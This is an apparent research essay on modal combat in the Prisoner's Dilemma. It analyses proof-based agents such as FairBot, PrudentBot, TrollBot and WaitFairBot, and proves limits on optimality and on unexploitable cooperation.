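Looking at the lowest world where a condition fails also shows that some conditions that look different are equivalent. James Payor proposed an agent that cooperates if PA proves that the opponent would cooperate given a proof of the agent's own cooperation. If A says that the agent cooperates and B that its opponent does, the agent's condition is □(□A → B), while FairBot's is □B. Since □B implies □(□A → B), the agent cooperates at any world where FairBot's condition holds. Conversely, suppose the agent cooperates at world n but B fails at some lower world, and let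 m be the lowest such world. B holds everywhere below m, so the agent cooperates everywhere below m, and □A is true at m. But B is false at m, so □A → B is false there, which contradicts the agent's cooperation at n. *Is there only one FairBot?* notes this equivalence, and also that Slepnev's original definition is equivalent to the one in the paper.

For modal agents, the calculation is quick enough to automate. *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that computes both agents' actions from their formulas. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote the program before anyone had thought of PrudentBot, and Barasz and colleagues say they found no agent as good as PrudentBot until they had the program.

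### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

PrudentBot's DefectBot test looks somewhat arbitrary. A commenter on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* calls it "a little hacked", because it checks whether the opponent would punish DefectBot's defection when it should check whether the opponent would punish one's own. A rank-0 agent that cooperates with FairBot and defects against CooperateBot would be neater.

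Barasz and colleagues prove that if X is a modal agent of rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

Since X has rank 0, its action depends only on a formula φ about its opponent's action against X. CooperateBot's cooperation is provable, so X's action against it is the value of φ when the opponent cooperates. By assumption, PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, so PA also proves that this proof exists, and hence that FairBot cooperates with X. X's action against FairBot is therefore also the value of φ when the opponent cooperates. Since X cooperates with FairBot, it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

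Assuming that X's cooperation is provable excludes no interesting cases, because FairBot cooperates only when it has such a proof, and without one there would be no mutual cooperation. A rank-0 agent cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot because both provably cooperate with it. They differ in how they treat DefectBot, which PrudentBot checks.

Two later proposals show how hard it is to get around the theorem. The discussion of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* includes a proposal for an agent that cooperates if PA proves both that the opponent would cooperate given a proof that the agent cooperates, and that the opponent would defect given a proof that the agent defects. In symbols, this condition is □(□A → B) ∧ □(□¬A → ¬B). The formula mentions the agent's own action, but Barasz and colleagues show that one can always eliminate such references, so the agent still has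 rank 0.

Against CooperateBot, □¬A and B are both true at world 0, so □¬A → ¬B is false there and the agent defects from world 1 onwards. By the theorem, it cannot cooperate with FairBot. The problem was discovered by another route: proving that FairBot would defect, given a proof of the agent's defection, requires assuming that PA is consistent, which cannot be assumed within PA.

*Yet More Modal Combat* avoids testing opponents against third parties because an opponent that found a DefectBot in place of its real counterpart might notice something odd and behave differently. The post's agent uses two theories, one weaker than the other. It defects if the weaker theory proves that the opponent cooperates, and cooperates if only the stronger theory proves it. The agent defects against CooperateBot, whose cooperation is easy to prove, and can cooperate with copies of itself.

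The post says that this agent also cooperates with some FairBots, but a commenter points out that it fails to do so when both the FairBot and the agent's weaker theory use PA. Without limits on proof length, the agent fails to cooperate with any FairBot whose theory is sound. If such a FairBot did cooperate, it would have found a proof that the agent cooperates, and even a weak theory can confirm that this proof exists by checking it line by line. The weaker theory would then prove that the FairBot cooperates, and the agent would defect. But a FairBot with a sound theory never cooperates with a defector, so both must defect. If the agent's first search allowed only short proofs, it might miss the FairBot's cooperation, and the two could then cooperate.

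## Why can no agent do best against every opponent?

PrudentBot optimises against CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and itself, meaning that no agent gets more than PrudentBot does against any of these four. But no agent optimises against every possible opponent. The proof takes only a few lines if opponents can be of any kind.

### Punishing one particular text

Barasz and colleagues show that no agent does best against every opponent. For any agent X, let Y be the opponent that defects if the code it reads is exactly X's, and cooperates otherwise. X gets at most 1 against Y, while DefectBot gets 3. If X is DefectBot, a copy of DefectBot with an added comment gets 3, because its code is no longer exactly X's.

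Y is easy to write. It compares its input with a stored copy of X's text, so it needs neither proof search nor access to its own code. It also halts on every input, so the result still holds if all opponents must halt.

The argument works for any agent X, including CooperateBot and PrudentBot, so it doesn't show that an agent loses anything by being unexploitable. It also doesn't show that X makes a mistake, since a copy of X with one extra comment would get at least 2 against Y.

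Opponents of this kind also prevent any agent from dominating another with a different text, even if the only difference is a comment. For any two such agents, some opponent cooperates with the first and defects against everyone else, so the first gets at least 2 against it and the second gets at most 1. Another opponent cooperates only with the second agent, which then does better than the first.

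### Earlier results about machines that read each other's code

Economists had already studied whether a machine could play rationally against every other machine. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) suggested that a game between Turing machines, a standard mathematical model of computer programs, could begin with the players exchanging their Gödel numbers. Binmore explored what it takes to model rational players as computing machines in the second part of the paper (1988).

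If two machines each run the other's code to predict its action and then choose the best reply, neither ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) considers a game in which each player chooses heads or tails, and explains that giving both players a halting oracle doesn't help. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program halts. A machine with one can predict ordinary machines, but it can't in general predict another machine that has one too.

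Anderlini (1990), in *Some notes on Church's thesis and the theory of games*, proved that no Turing machine always plays the correct strategy given its opponent's choice. He showed that this still holds when we consider only machines that optimise, so the difficulty doesn't come only from badly designed opponents. He interpreted his results as following from the fact that it is not always possible to decide whether a player is rational.

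The heads-or-tails game shows how such a result can arise. Suppose that player 1 wins if the two choices differ, player 2 wins if they match, and a program that runs forever counts as choosing heads. Let P be any program for player 1. Player 2's program runs P on player 2's own code and returns whatever answer P returns. If P runs forever, so does player 2's program, and both count as choosing heads. The choices match in both cases, so P makes the wrong choice given its opponent's choice, whereas player 2's program makes the right choice against every opponent.

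The argument depends on the default action, which is the action a player is counted as taking if their program runs forever. If the default were heads for player 1 but tails for player 2, player 1 could always win by running player 2's program and returning the opposite. In general, a player can reply correctly to every program by running it first if the player's own default action is a best reply to the opponent's.

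*Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium* (Canning, 1992) found that two agents whose algorithms are common knowledge can both act rationally if the games are limited to a natural subset of solvable games and the opponents to those whose algorithms are also rational. The outcome is then a Nash equilibrium. Rationality is possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but each domain requires its own algorithm, so no single algorithm is rational on all of them.

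Anderlini's theorem is about choosing the best action given the opponent's action. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that action is always to defect, so DefectBot always chooses correctly in this sense. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational. But a player who submits a program also influences what the opponent does, because the opponent reads that program. FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself and gets 2, while DefectBot gets only 1 against FairBot, even though defecting is the best reply to FairBot's action.

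In the one-shot game, each opponent has at least one best reply among programs, because only four payoffs are possible and one of them must be the highest that any program gets against that opponent. But when the game repeats, a best reply may not exist. Nachbar and Zame, in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, found computable strategies to which no computable strategy is a best response. *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (2020) determines which games have such strategies when payoffs are long-run averages.

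### Separating two modal agents

A modal agent treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike, so it can't punish an opponent for its exact text. One might therefore hope that some modal agent does best against every modal opponent.

However, modal agents can still punish behaviour. Barasz and colleagues state that if two modal agents X and Y act differently against some modal agent, then there is a modal agent Z that cooperates with X and defects against Y. They don't give a proof, but one follows quickly from the facts about worlds in the previous section.

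Let W be a modal agent that X and Y treat differently, and suppose first that X cooperates with W while Y defects. X's action against W is the same at all high enough worlds, so for some n, PA+n proves that X cooperates with W. Let Z cooperate with an opponent V exactly when PA+n proves that V cooperates with W:

Z(V) = C if and only if □(¬□ⁿ⊥ → [V(W) = C]).

Here □ⁿ means n boxes in a row, and ¬□ⁿ⊥ is true at world n and above, so a PA proof that assumes it is a proof in PA+n. By the choice of n, Z cooperates with X. Y defects against W, and PA+n is sound, so PA+n does not prove that Y cooperates with W, and Z defects against Y. If X is the one that defects against W, the formula has D in place of C inside the square brackets. Z is a modal agent because its formula mentions only its opponent's action against W, and does so inside a box.

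X gets at least 2 against Z, and Y gets at most 1. Swapping X and Y in the proof gives another modal agent against which Y does better than X, so neither dominates the other.

PrudentBot and FairBot are a good example. They get the same payoffs against DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot, and PrudentBot gets more against CooperateBot, so it is tempting to say that PrudentBot dominates FairBot. But consider the opponent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other agent cooperates with CooperateBot. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, and PA proves it, so this opponent cooperates with FairBot. FairBot cooperates in return and gets 2. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so this opponent defects against PrudentBot, which gets 1. (This opponent is a proof-searching version of the bot that copies its opponent's move against CooperateBot.)

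DefectBot can do better than PrudentBot too. Against an opponent that cooperates exactly when PA proves that the other agent defects against FairBot, DefectBot gets 3 and PrudentBot gets 1.

### Agents that act alike but get different payoffs

The proof covers agents that act differently against some opponent. Two modal agents can also take the same action against every opponent and still get different payoffs, because opponents respond to what they can prove about an agent. For example, suppose SlowCooperateBot ignores its opponent and cooperates exactly when PA is consistent. PA is consistent, so SlowCooperateBot always cooperates, like CooperateBot. But PA can't prove that SlowCooperateBot cooperates, so FairBot defects against it. CooperateBot therefore gets 2 against FairBot, while SlowCooperateBot gets 0.

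Still, CooperateBot doesn't dominate SlowCooperateBot. An opponent might defect exactly when PA proves that the other agent cooperates with DefectBot. It would then defect against CooperateBot, which gets 0, and cooperate with SlowCooperateBot, which gets 2.

The same method works for any two modal agents whose actions against some modal agent W differ at even one world m. World m is the only world at which □ᵐ⁺¹⊥ is true and □ᵐ⊥ is false. An opponent can therefore use the formula

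□((□ᵐ⁺¹⊥ ∧ ¬□ᵐ⊥) → [V(W) = C])

to check whether V cooperates with W at world m, whatever V does at other worlds. The opponent that cooperates when this formula is true cooperates with one of the two agents and defects against the other. Replacing C by D in the formula gives an opponent that does the reverse.

In the only remaining case, the two agents take the same actions at every world against every modal agent. A modal opponent's action depends only on these actions, so every modal opponent acts the same way against both agents, and the two get the same payoff against each opponent. Therefore no modal agent dominates another.

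Two natural definitions of a best modal agent fail as a result. If a best agent must dominate all the others, none exists. If it only has to be undominated, every modal agent qualifies, including CooperateBot, which gets 0 against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues were looking for a definition that at least one modal agent meets and at least one fails.

### TrollBot

The separating opponents depend on which two agents one wants to separate. TrollBot is a single modal agent that causes trouble for all unexploitable agents at once. It cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot:

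TrollBot(X) = C if and only if □[X(DefectBot) = C].

Every unexploitable agent defects against DefectBot. Since PA is sound, it cannot prove that such an agent cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects against it. The unexploitable agent must then defect as well and gets 1. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, and PA proves this, so TrollBot and CooperateBot cooperate with each other and CooperateBot gets 2.

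An agent can even get 3 against TrollBot. Let G be the agent that cooperates with Y exactly when PA proves that Y defects against DefectBot. PA proves that DefectBot defects against itself, so G cooperates with DefectBot, and so TrollBot cooperates with G. But PA does not prove that TrollBot defects against DefectBot, so G defects against TrollBot.

We can check all these matches with the method of worlds. In the table, each group of four letters gives the actions at world 0, world 1, world 2, and all worlds from 3 up. The last letter gives the true action.

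| Agent | Its action against DefectBot | TrollBot's action against it | Its action against TrollBot | Its payoff against TrollBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | C C C C | C C C C | C C C C | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | D D D D | C D D D | D D D D | 1 |
| **FairBot** | C D D D | C C D D | C C C D | 1 |
| **PrudentBot** | C D D D | C C D D | C C C D | 1 |
| **G** | C C C C | C C C C | C D D D | 3 |

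TrollBot cooperates with an agent at a given world if the agent cooperates with DefectBot at all lower worlds. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 but defects at world 1, so TrollBot cooperates with FairBot at worlds 0 and 1 and defects from world 2 on. FairBot cooperates with TrollBot for one world longer, through world 2, because it defects only if TrollBot defects at a lower world. The same happens with PrudentBot, because TrollBot passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test at every world.

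G's action depends on what it can prove about TrollBot's action against DefectBot. The DefectBot row shows that TrollBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 and defects at every higher world. Because of world 0, PA can't prove that TrollBot defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can. If G searched for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA, it would find this proof, cooperate with TrollBot, and get only 2.

Some agents get 3 without relying on a weak theory in this way. One such agent cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. It provably cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with it. TrollBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, so no sound theory proves that it defects, and the agent therefore defects against TrollBot and gets 3. It would still get 3 if it used PA+n for any n.

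No agent, modal or not, does best against both DefectBot and TrollBot. To get 1 against DefectBot, an agent must defect against it. PA then does not prove that the agent cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot defects and the agent gets at most 1, although G gets 3 against TrollBot. This argument uses the same two opponents for every agent, and neither compares texts, whereas an opponent that punishes X's text has to be different for each X.

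Every unexploitable agent gets 1 against TrollBot, when it could have got 3. It would have to give up unexploitability to get more, because every agent that gets 2 or 3 against TrollBot cooperates with DefectBot and gets 0 there. Another opponent from Barasz and colleagues, a slow version of FairBot called WaitFairBot, is relevant to the separate question of whether an unexploitable agent must also miss chances that other unexploitable agents would take.

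### Which opponents should count?

Barasz and colleagues don't expect anyone to meet a TrollBot that arose naturally. A rule that excluded TrollBot for judging agents by how they treat a third party would also exclude PrudentBot, which cooperates only with agents that provably defect against DefectBot. TrollBot cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so no agent can get both PrudentBot and TrollBot to cooperate with it.

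If the list of opponents is short enough, an agent can optimise against all of them, but the best agent depends on the list. When the only opponents are CooperateBot, FairBot and TrollBot, one optimal agent is a program that cooperates with the exact texts of FairBot and DefectBot and defects against everyone else. It gets 3, 2 and 3, the highest possible score against each, while PrudentBot gets 3, 2 and 1. PrudentBot optimises against all four opponents on a second list, CooperateBot, DefectBot, FairBot and PrudentBot itself, while the other program gets 0 against DefectBot and only 1 against PrudentBot. This is a small example of Canning's finding that each domain requires its own algorithm.

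### JustBot

An agent that gets 1 against TrollBot has arguably not made a mistake in that match. TrollBot was going to defect because of what the agent does against DefectBot, so the agent could do no better than to defect too. In the announcement of their paper, Barasz and colleagues therefore consider a weaker kind of optimality, which only requires an agent to make the right decision in every match, even if some opponents punish it for its decisions in other matches. They argue that modal agents have difficulty meeting this standard too, partly because an opponent can mimic another agent so closely that no modal agent can treat the two differently.

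JustBot is such a mimic, since it acts exactly as FairBot does, but the right decision against each is different. If an agent defects against FairBot, FairBot defects too. An agent loses nothing by defecting against JustBot, because JustBot's action depends only on how the agent acts against FairBot. The agent does best to cooperate with FairBot, so that JustBot cooperates as well, and to defect against JustBot.

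The program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text carries out this plan and gets 2 against FairBot and 3 against JustBot. A modal agent can't do this, because it gets the same payoff against both. FairBot is unexploitable, so that payoff is at most 2.

The highest payoff any modal agent gets against JustBot is 2, so a modal agent that gets 2 is optimal within that class. It is not optimal among all programs, because a program that is free to compare texts can get 3. The best action against JustBot can therefore be different for a modal agent than for a program that compares texts.

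An agent can also tell JustBot from FairBot without comparing texts. Barasz and colleagues suggest studying agents whose formulas can refer to all opponents at once, which modal formulas can't do. One such agent cooperates with Y if some formal system proves both that Y is unexploitable and that Y cooperates with the agent. Suppose the system is sound, contains PA, and is strong enough to prove that FairBot is unexploitable. The agent and FairBot then cooperate with each other, by the same Löbian argument as for two FairBots. JustBot also cooperates with the agent, because it finds the proof that the agent cooperates with FairBot. But JustBot is exploitable, so a sound system can't prove that it is unexploitable. The agent therefore defects against JustBot and gets 3.

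According to the announcement, allowing formulas of this kind would remove the obstacles to optimality that the paper describes, though it might introduce new ones. That seems too optimistic about TrollBot. The agent in the example is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot, so it still gets 1 against TrollBot.

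## Must every unexploitable agent miss some chance to cooperate?

Arbital asks whether an unexploitable modal agent could cooperate with every opponent that cooperates with anybody, and answers no, citing TrollBot, which cooperates only with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. But those agents are all exploitable, so no unexploitable agent had a chance to cooperate with TrollBot. The opponent that defects against X's exact text is no better as an example, because X's programmer can avoid the defection by adding a comment.

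A fairer test would count only opponents that seek mutual cooperation. Here, an opponent counts as seeking it if the opponent is unexploitable, at least one unexploitable agent cooperates with it, and all it considers about another agent is whether that agent provably cooperates with it. Such an opponent doesn't punish agents for how they act elsewhere. No agent gets more than 2 from an unexploitable opponent, so mutual cooperation is the best possible result against each of these opponents.

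Barasz and colleagues describe a family of such opponents and claim that every modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with most of the family.

### An opponent that waits

The family has one member for each whole number K. Barasz and colleagues define it by

WaitFairBot_K(X) = C if and only if ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → [X(WaitFairBot_K) = C]).

The first half of the formula says that PA+K is consistent. The second half says that PA+K proves that X cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. (For K = 0, read □⁰⊥ as ⊥ and PA+0 as PA.)

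PA+K is consistent, so the first half is true, and whether WaitFairBot_K cooperates with X depends only on the second. WaitFairBot_K is unexploitable because PA+K is sound. The first half affects how much other agents can prove about WaitFairBot_K. PA+K can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove that WaitFairBot_K cooperates with anyone, not even with CooperateBot. PA+(K+1) can prove that PA+K is consistent, so it can prove that WaitFairBot_K cooperates with CooperateBot.

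In terms of worlds, where □φ is true at a world if φ is true at all lower ones, the formula comes to two rules:

- At worlds 0 to K, WaitFairBot_K defects against everyone.
- At any world n above K, it cooperates with X if X has cooperated with it at every world from K to n − 1, and otherwise defects.

The waiting, not the strength of the theory, causes the problem. Without its first half, the formula would describe a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+K instead of PA, and the ordinary FairBot cooperates with that agent at every world.

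### Why modal agents fail when K is large

Barasz and colleagues say they tried to include a proof of their claim, but it took up too much space. In a footnote, they suggest using induction on agents and on the parts of their formulas. With the rules above, the proof is short.

Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot.

1. For some n, X defects against DefectBot at world n and at every higher world, because a modal agent's true action is the one it takes at all high enough worlds. (*Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* proves that the action always settles, however the opponent behaves.)
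2. At worlds 0 to K + 1, X acts against WaitFairBot_K exactly as it acts against DefectBot. X's action at a world depends only on what its opponent does at lower worlds, against X and against the simpler agents in X's formula. Up to world K, WaitFairBot_K defects against all of them, and so does DefectBot.
3. Suppose K is at least n. Then X defects against DefectBot at world K, so it also defects against WaitFairBot_K at world K.
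4. Above world K, WaitFairBot_K cooperates with X only if X cooperated at world K. X didn't, so WaitFairBot_K defects against X at every world.

The result also holds for K = n − 1. In that case X defects at world K + 1, by steps 1 and 2, so WaitFairBot_K may cooperate at world K + 1 but defects at every world above it.

X's formula gives a large enough K. Against DefectBot, every statement in the formula that the opponent cooperates is false, so only □, ⊥ and the logical connectives are left. If boxes are nested at most d deep, the formula's value can't change after world d. So n is at most d, and X fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot_d and every later member of the family.

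The main text correctly claims that X and WaitFairBot_K don't reach *mutual* cooperation. The stronger claim in the footnote, that X itself defects against WaitFairBot_K, is true if X is unexploitable, since WaitFairBot_K defects, but it can be false for other agents. One counterexample is the modal agent that cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects against CooperateBot. This agent defects against DefectBot. WaitFairBot_K cooperates with CooperateBot, so PA has no proof that it defects against CooperateBot, and the agent cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. But the agent defects at world K, where WaitFairBot_K still looks like DefectBot, so WaitFairBot_K defects and the agent gets 0.

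### PrudentBot against WaitFairBot₂

PrudentBot cooperates with DefectBot at world 0 and defects from world 1 on, so n = 1 and PrudentBot fails against every WaitFairBot, including the one with K = 0. The table shows the match for K = 2, together with two FairBots that search for proofs in theories stronger than PA.

| Agent | Opponent | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 | World 4 and above |
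|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **PrudentBot** | DefectBot | C | D | D | D | D |
| **PrudentBot** | WaitFairBot₂ | C | D | D | D | D |
| **WaitFairBot₂** | PrudentBot | D | D | D | D | D |
| **PA+2 FairBot** | WaitFairBot₂ | C | C | C | D | D |
| **WaitFairBot₂** | PA+2 FairBot | D | D | D | C | D |
| **PA+3 FairBot** | WaitFairBot₂ | C | C | C | C | C |
| **WaitFairBot₂** | PA+3 FairBot | D | D | D | C | C |

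WaitFairBot₂ passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test at every world. It fails the cooperation test because it defects at world 0 and PrudentBot searches for a proof of cooperation in PA. Both agents get 1, although the PA+3 FairBot gets 2 against the same opponent.

In the discussion of the announcement by Barasz and colleagues, LaVictoire concedes that PrudentBot sometimes ends up in mutual defection when it could have achieved mutual cooperation. He says this happens only against complicated agents that nobody would realistically submit.

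An agent could try to avoid the loss by cooperating whenever it can't prove anything either way. A commenter in the same discussion suggested a version of this for opponents with very long code. LaVictoire objected that it would reward programs for making themselves impossible to analyse and then defecting. Another commenter worried that the opposite policy, defecting when nothing can be proved, amounts to defecting against anyone sufficiently smarter than oneself. LaVictoire disagreed, citing a FairBot variant that alternates between looking for proofs that its opponent cooperates and proofs that it defects, up to a high limit. In general, working out what this agent does takes a strong theory. But it acts on a simple proof as soon as it finds one, so FairBot and PrudentBot both cooperate with it. A simple proof is never enough with WaitFairBot_K, which makes it harder for other agents to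 cooperate with it.

The two-agent version of the failure, where the missed chance is one to exploit, doesn't need a slow opponent. A commenter on the announcement defines UnfairBot, which cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X *defects* against it, and proves that no modal agent gets both FairBot and UnfairBot to cooperate. At world 0 every □ statement is true, so a modal agent takes the same action there against everybody. But FairBot cooperates only with agents that cooperate with it at every world, and UnfairBot only with agents that defect against it at every world, so no modal agent can satisfy both at world 0. A modal agent that cooperates with FairBot therefore gets at most 1 from UnfairBot, while DefectBot gets 3. The program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact text gets 2 from FairBot and 3 from UnfairBot. UnfairBot is about as exploitable as an agent can be, so it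 doesn't seek mutual cooperation, but like WaitFairBot's, its action depends only on how X acts against it.

### One agent for each K, but none for all

The PA+3 FairBot in the table is an instance of a general pattern. The PA+m FairBot cooperates with Z exactly when PA+m proves that Z cooperates with it:

□(¬□ᵐ⊥ → [Z(PA+m FairBot) = C]).

At world n, the PA+m FairBot checks what Z did at worlds m to n − 1. At worlds 0 to m there is nothing to check, so it cooperates with everyone. If m is greater than K, WaitFairBot_K has started to cooperate by the first world that the FairBot checks, and each agent then goes on cooperating because the other does. If m is K or less, the FairBot's checks include world K, where WaitFairBot_K defects, so the FairBot stops cooperating. The PA+m FairBot therefore cooperates with exactly the first m WaitFairBots, those with K from 0 to m − 1.

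PA+m is sound for every m, so all these FairBots are unexploitable. Two statements that sound alike therefore have different answers:

- For every K, there is an unexploitable modal agent that cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. This is true, since the PA+(K+1) FairBot does.
- There is an unexploitable modal agent that cooperates with WaitFairBot_K for every K. This is false, because each modal agent has its own n.

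According to the announcement, a modal agent checks proofs at only finitely many levels of the series PA, PA+1, PA+2 and so on, and two opponents can look the same at all of those levels but still require different actions.

Adding finitely many more agents doesn't help either. For any finite list of modal agents that defect against DefectBot, the WaitFairBot with K equal to the largest n on the list defects against all of them. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses the same idea for matching pennies, the heads-or-tails game from the previous section. For any finite set of modal agents in one role, the post constructs a modal agent in the other role that beats them all. This agent reacts to what they do at a world high enough that their actions have settled.

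Picking a very large m has a drawback, because no modal agent can get cooperation both from PrudentBot and from even one WaitFairBot. PrudentBot cooperates with X only if PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, which means that X defects against DefectBot at every world from 1 on. Such an X has n at most 1, so it fails against every WaitFairBot.

LaVictoire's preferred version of PrudentBot, which uses PA+N for the DefectBot test, is more tolerant. He says that a PrudentBot with PA for the cooperation test and PA+100 for the DefectBot test cooperates with one that uses PA+99 and PA+1000 for the same tests. The second bot also cooperates with the first 99 WaitFairBots. The ordinary PrudentBot would defect against this second bot.

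### Reading K from the code

So far, this could be true only of modal agents. A program that reads its opponent's text can recognise WaitFairBot_K for any K, because the definitions differ only in one number. Let R be the program that cooperates if its opponent's text is that of WaitFairBot_K for some K, and defects otherwise. R halts on every input, so PA proves that R cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. PA+K therefore proves it too, so WaitFairBot_K cooperates in return. R cooperates with no other programs, so it is unexploitable, and it gets 2 against every WaitFairBot_K.

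R is a longer CliqueBot, but an agent that relies on proofs can do the same. Let PA+ω be the theory with all the axioms of PA+1, PA+2 and so on, and let F be the FairBot that searches PA+ω. No modal formula can describe F, because a modal formula is finite and so can refer to only finitely many of these theories.

F cooperates with every WaitFairBot. Suppose there is a proof in PA+K that F cooperates with WaitFairBot_K. PA+ω proves that this proof exists, and it has the consistency of PA+K as an axiom. These are the two halves of WaitFairBot_K's condition, so PA+ω proves that WaitFairBot_K cooperates with F, and F therefore cooperates. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA+K proves that if F's cooperation is provable in PA+K, then F cooperates. Löb's theorem also holds for PA+K, so PA+K proves that F cooperates. WaitFairBot_K therefore cooperates too.

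But F has the same problem. PA+ω can't prove its own consistency, so an opponent that waits for the consistency of PA+ω will defect against F, just as WaitFairBot₀ defects against FairBot. One could add that consistency as an axiom, but another opponent could then wait for the consistency of the stronger theory.

### Truths that no agent can list

Every unexploitable agent, however clever, must miss some chance to cooperate. One can prove this from standard facts about computation, without assuming anything about how the agent works. Barasz and colleagues don't give this argument. LaVictoire comes close to it in the discussion, where he tells a commenter that an agent can't search through all possible cooperators because the class of cooperators is undecidable.

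For any computer program p, let φ be the statement that p never halts. Let Y_φ be the agent for which

Y_φ(Z) = C if and only if φ ∧ □[Z(Y_φ) = C].

If φ is false, Y_φ defects against everyone. If φ is true, Y_φ cooperates with every agent that provably cooperates with it. Either way it is unexploitable, for the same reason as FairBot. WaitFairBot₀ is the member of this family for which p searches PA's proofs for a contradiction.

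Goldbach's conjecture provides another example. It states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody has proved or refuted it. Let p check these numbers one after another and halt if it finds an exception. An agent that provably cooperates with Y_φ then gets 2 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false.

Now let X be any unexploitable agent, whether it is a program or a formula of arithmetic.

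1. Go through all the proofs in PA, and whenever one of them proves that X cooperates with Y_φ for some φ of this kind, write φ on a list. A program can do this.
2. Every φ on the list is true. PA is sound, so X does cooperate with Y_φ. X is unexploitable, so Y_φ cooperates with X, which it does only if φ is true.
3. Some true statement of this kind is missing from the list. If none were missing, a program could find out whether any given program p halts. It would run p and extend the list at the same time, until either p halted or the statement that p never halts turned up. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this for every p.
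4. Let ψ be a true statement that is missing. PA doesn't prove that X cooperates with Y_ψ, so Y_ψ defects against X. X is unexploitable, so it defects too and gets 1.
5. Another unexploitable agent gets 2 against Y_ψ. It is the program that cooperates with the exact text of Y_ψ and defects against everyone else. PA proves that this program cooperates with Y_ψ, and ψ is true, so Y_ψ cooperates in return.

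So every unexploitable agent, modal or not, must miss some chance to cooperate, as long as opponents can be arbitrary formulas.

A FairBot that searches a sound theory S containing PA misses the chance to cooperate with Y_φ exactly when S doesn't prove φ. If S proves φ, the FairBot cooperates, by the argument just used for F with φ in place of the consistency of PA+K. If S doesn't prove φ, it doesn't prove that Y_φ cooperates either, so the FairBot defects. A FairBot that searches a stronger theory therefore cooperates with more of these agents. But S never proves its own consistency, which is a statement of the required kind (a search for a contradiction in S never halts), so every such FairBot misses some chance to cooperate.

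It wouldn't help X to know which of these statements are true, because Y_φ cooperates only if PA can prove that the other agent will cooperate. Suppose an agent is defined by a formula that makes it cooperate with Y_φ exactly when φ is true. If φ is true but PA can't prove it, then PA can't prove that this agent cooperates, so Y_φ defects and the agent gets 0.

It is a little odd to call this a missed chance, though. The program in step 5 does better than X because its text happens to name the right opponent. Its author could be confident that it was unexploitable only by knowing that ψ is true, and if ψ is Goldbach's conjecture, no one today knows that. X gets less than it could have, but it's hard to say that X's author made a mistake.

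### Is Y_ψ singling X out?

A sceptic might suspect that Y_ψ is the text-punishing opponent in another form. For any X, one can choose p to search for a PA proof that X cooperates with Y_φ and halt if it finds one. (The recursion theorem allows p and Y_φ to refer to each other.) If p halted, X would cooperate with an opponent that defects, so p never halts and φ is true. But with this p, Y_φ cooperates only if PA has *no* proof that X cooperates with it, which rules out cooperating with X from the start.

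Even this opponent differs from the one that compares texts, because adding a comment to X doesn't help. If PA proves that the new version acts as X does, Y_φ defects against it too. Many of the missed opponents also have nothing to do with X in particular. FairBot fails against Y_φ for every true φ of this kind that PA can't prove, and the definition of WaitFairBot₀, for example, doesn't mention FairBot. For an arbitrary X, however, the argument shows only that the list is missing some ψ, not that it is missing one a sceptic would accept as unrelated to X.

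### What each version of the claim says about unexploitability

There have been three versions so far of the claim that an unexploitable agent must do worse than it could have, each for a different set of opponents. They differ in which agents do worse, and in whether an agent would have to become exploitable to avoid it.

| Opponents that count | Example | Agents that miss out | Their payoff | Highest payoff any agent gets | Can an unexploitable agent get it? |
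|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any opponent | Defects against exactly X's text, otherwise cooperates | Every X, exploitable or not | At most 1 | 3 | Yes |
| Any modal opponent | TrollBot | Every unexploitable agent | 1 | 3 | No |
| Only opponents that seek mutual cooperation | WaitFairBot_K, for large K | Every unexploitable modal agent | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Only opponents that seek mutual cooperation | Y_ψ, with ψ depending on X | Every unexploitable agent | 1 | 2 | Yes |

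In the first version, exploitable agents lose too. In the other two, CooperateBot misses no chance to cooperate. TrollBot and every WaitFairBot cooperate with it, and Y_φ does too whenever φ is true. But CooperateBot gets 0 against Y_φ whenever φ is false.

The agent that does better against Y_ψ is unexploitable, unlike the agents that do better against TrollBot. For each opponent like Y_ψ, some unexploitable agent cooperates with it, but no single unexploitable agent cooperates with them all.

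### Opponents that have to halt

The general argument depends on opponents Y_φ that are formulas of arithmetic rather than ordinary programs. A program that followed the definition of Y_φ would have to establish that p never halts, and if φ is true, running p can't establish this, however long it runs. So in general, no program that always halts could replace Y_φ.

Suppose Y_φ could check only that p runs for at least a million steps, which it could do in finite time. PA proves every true statement of this kind, because the run can be written out as a proof, so FairBot would cooperate with the opponent whenever the statement was true. The argument would no longer show that FairBot misses a chance to cooperate. This doesn't prove that FairBot, or any other agent, cooperates with every halting opponent that seeks mutual cooperation. A program that must halt has to stop searching for proofs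 at some point, and may stop before it reaches the one it needs.

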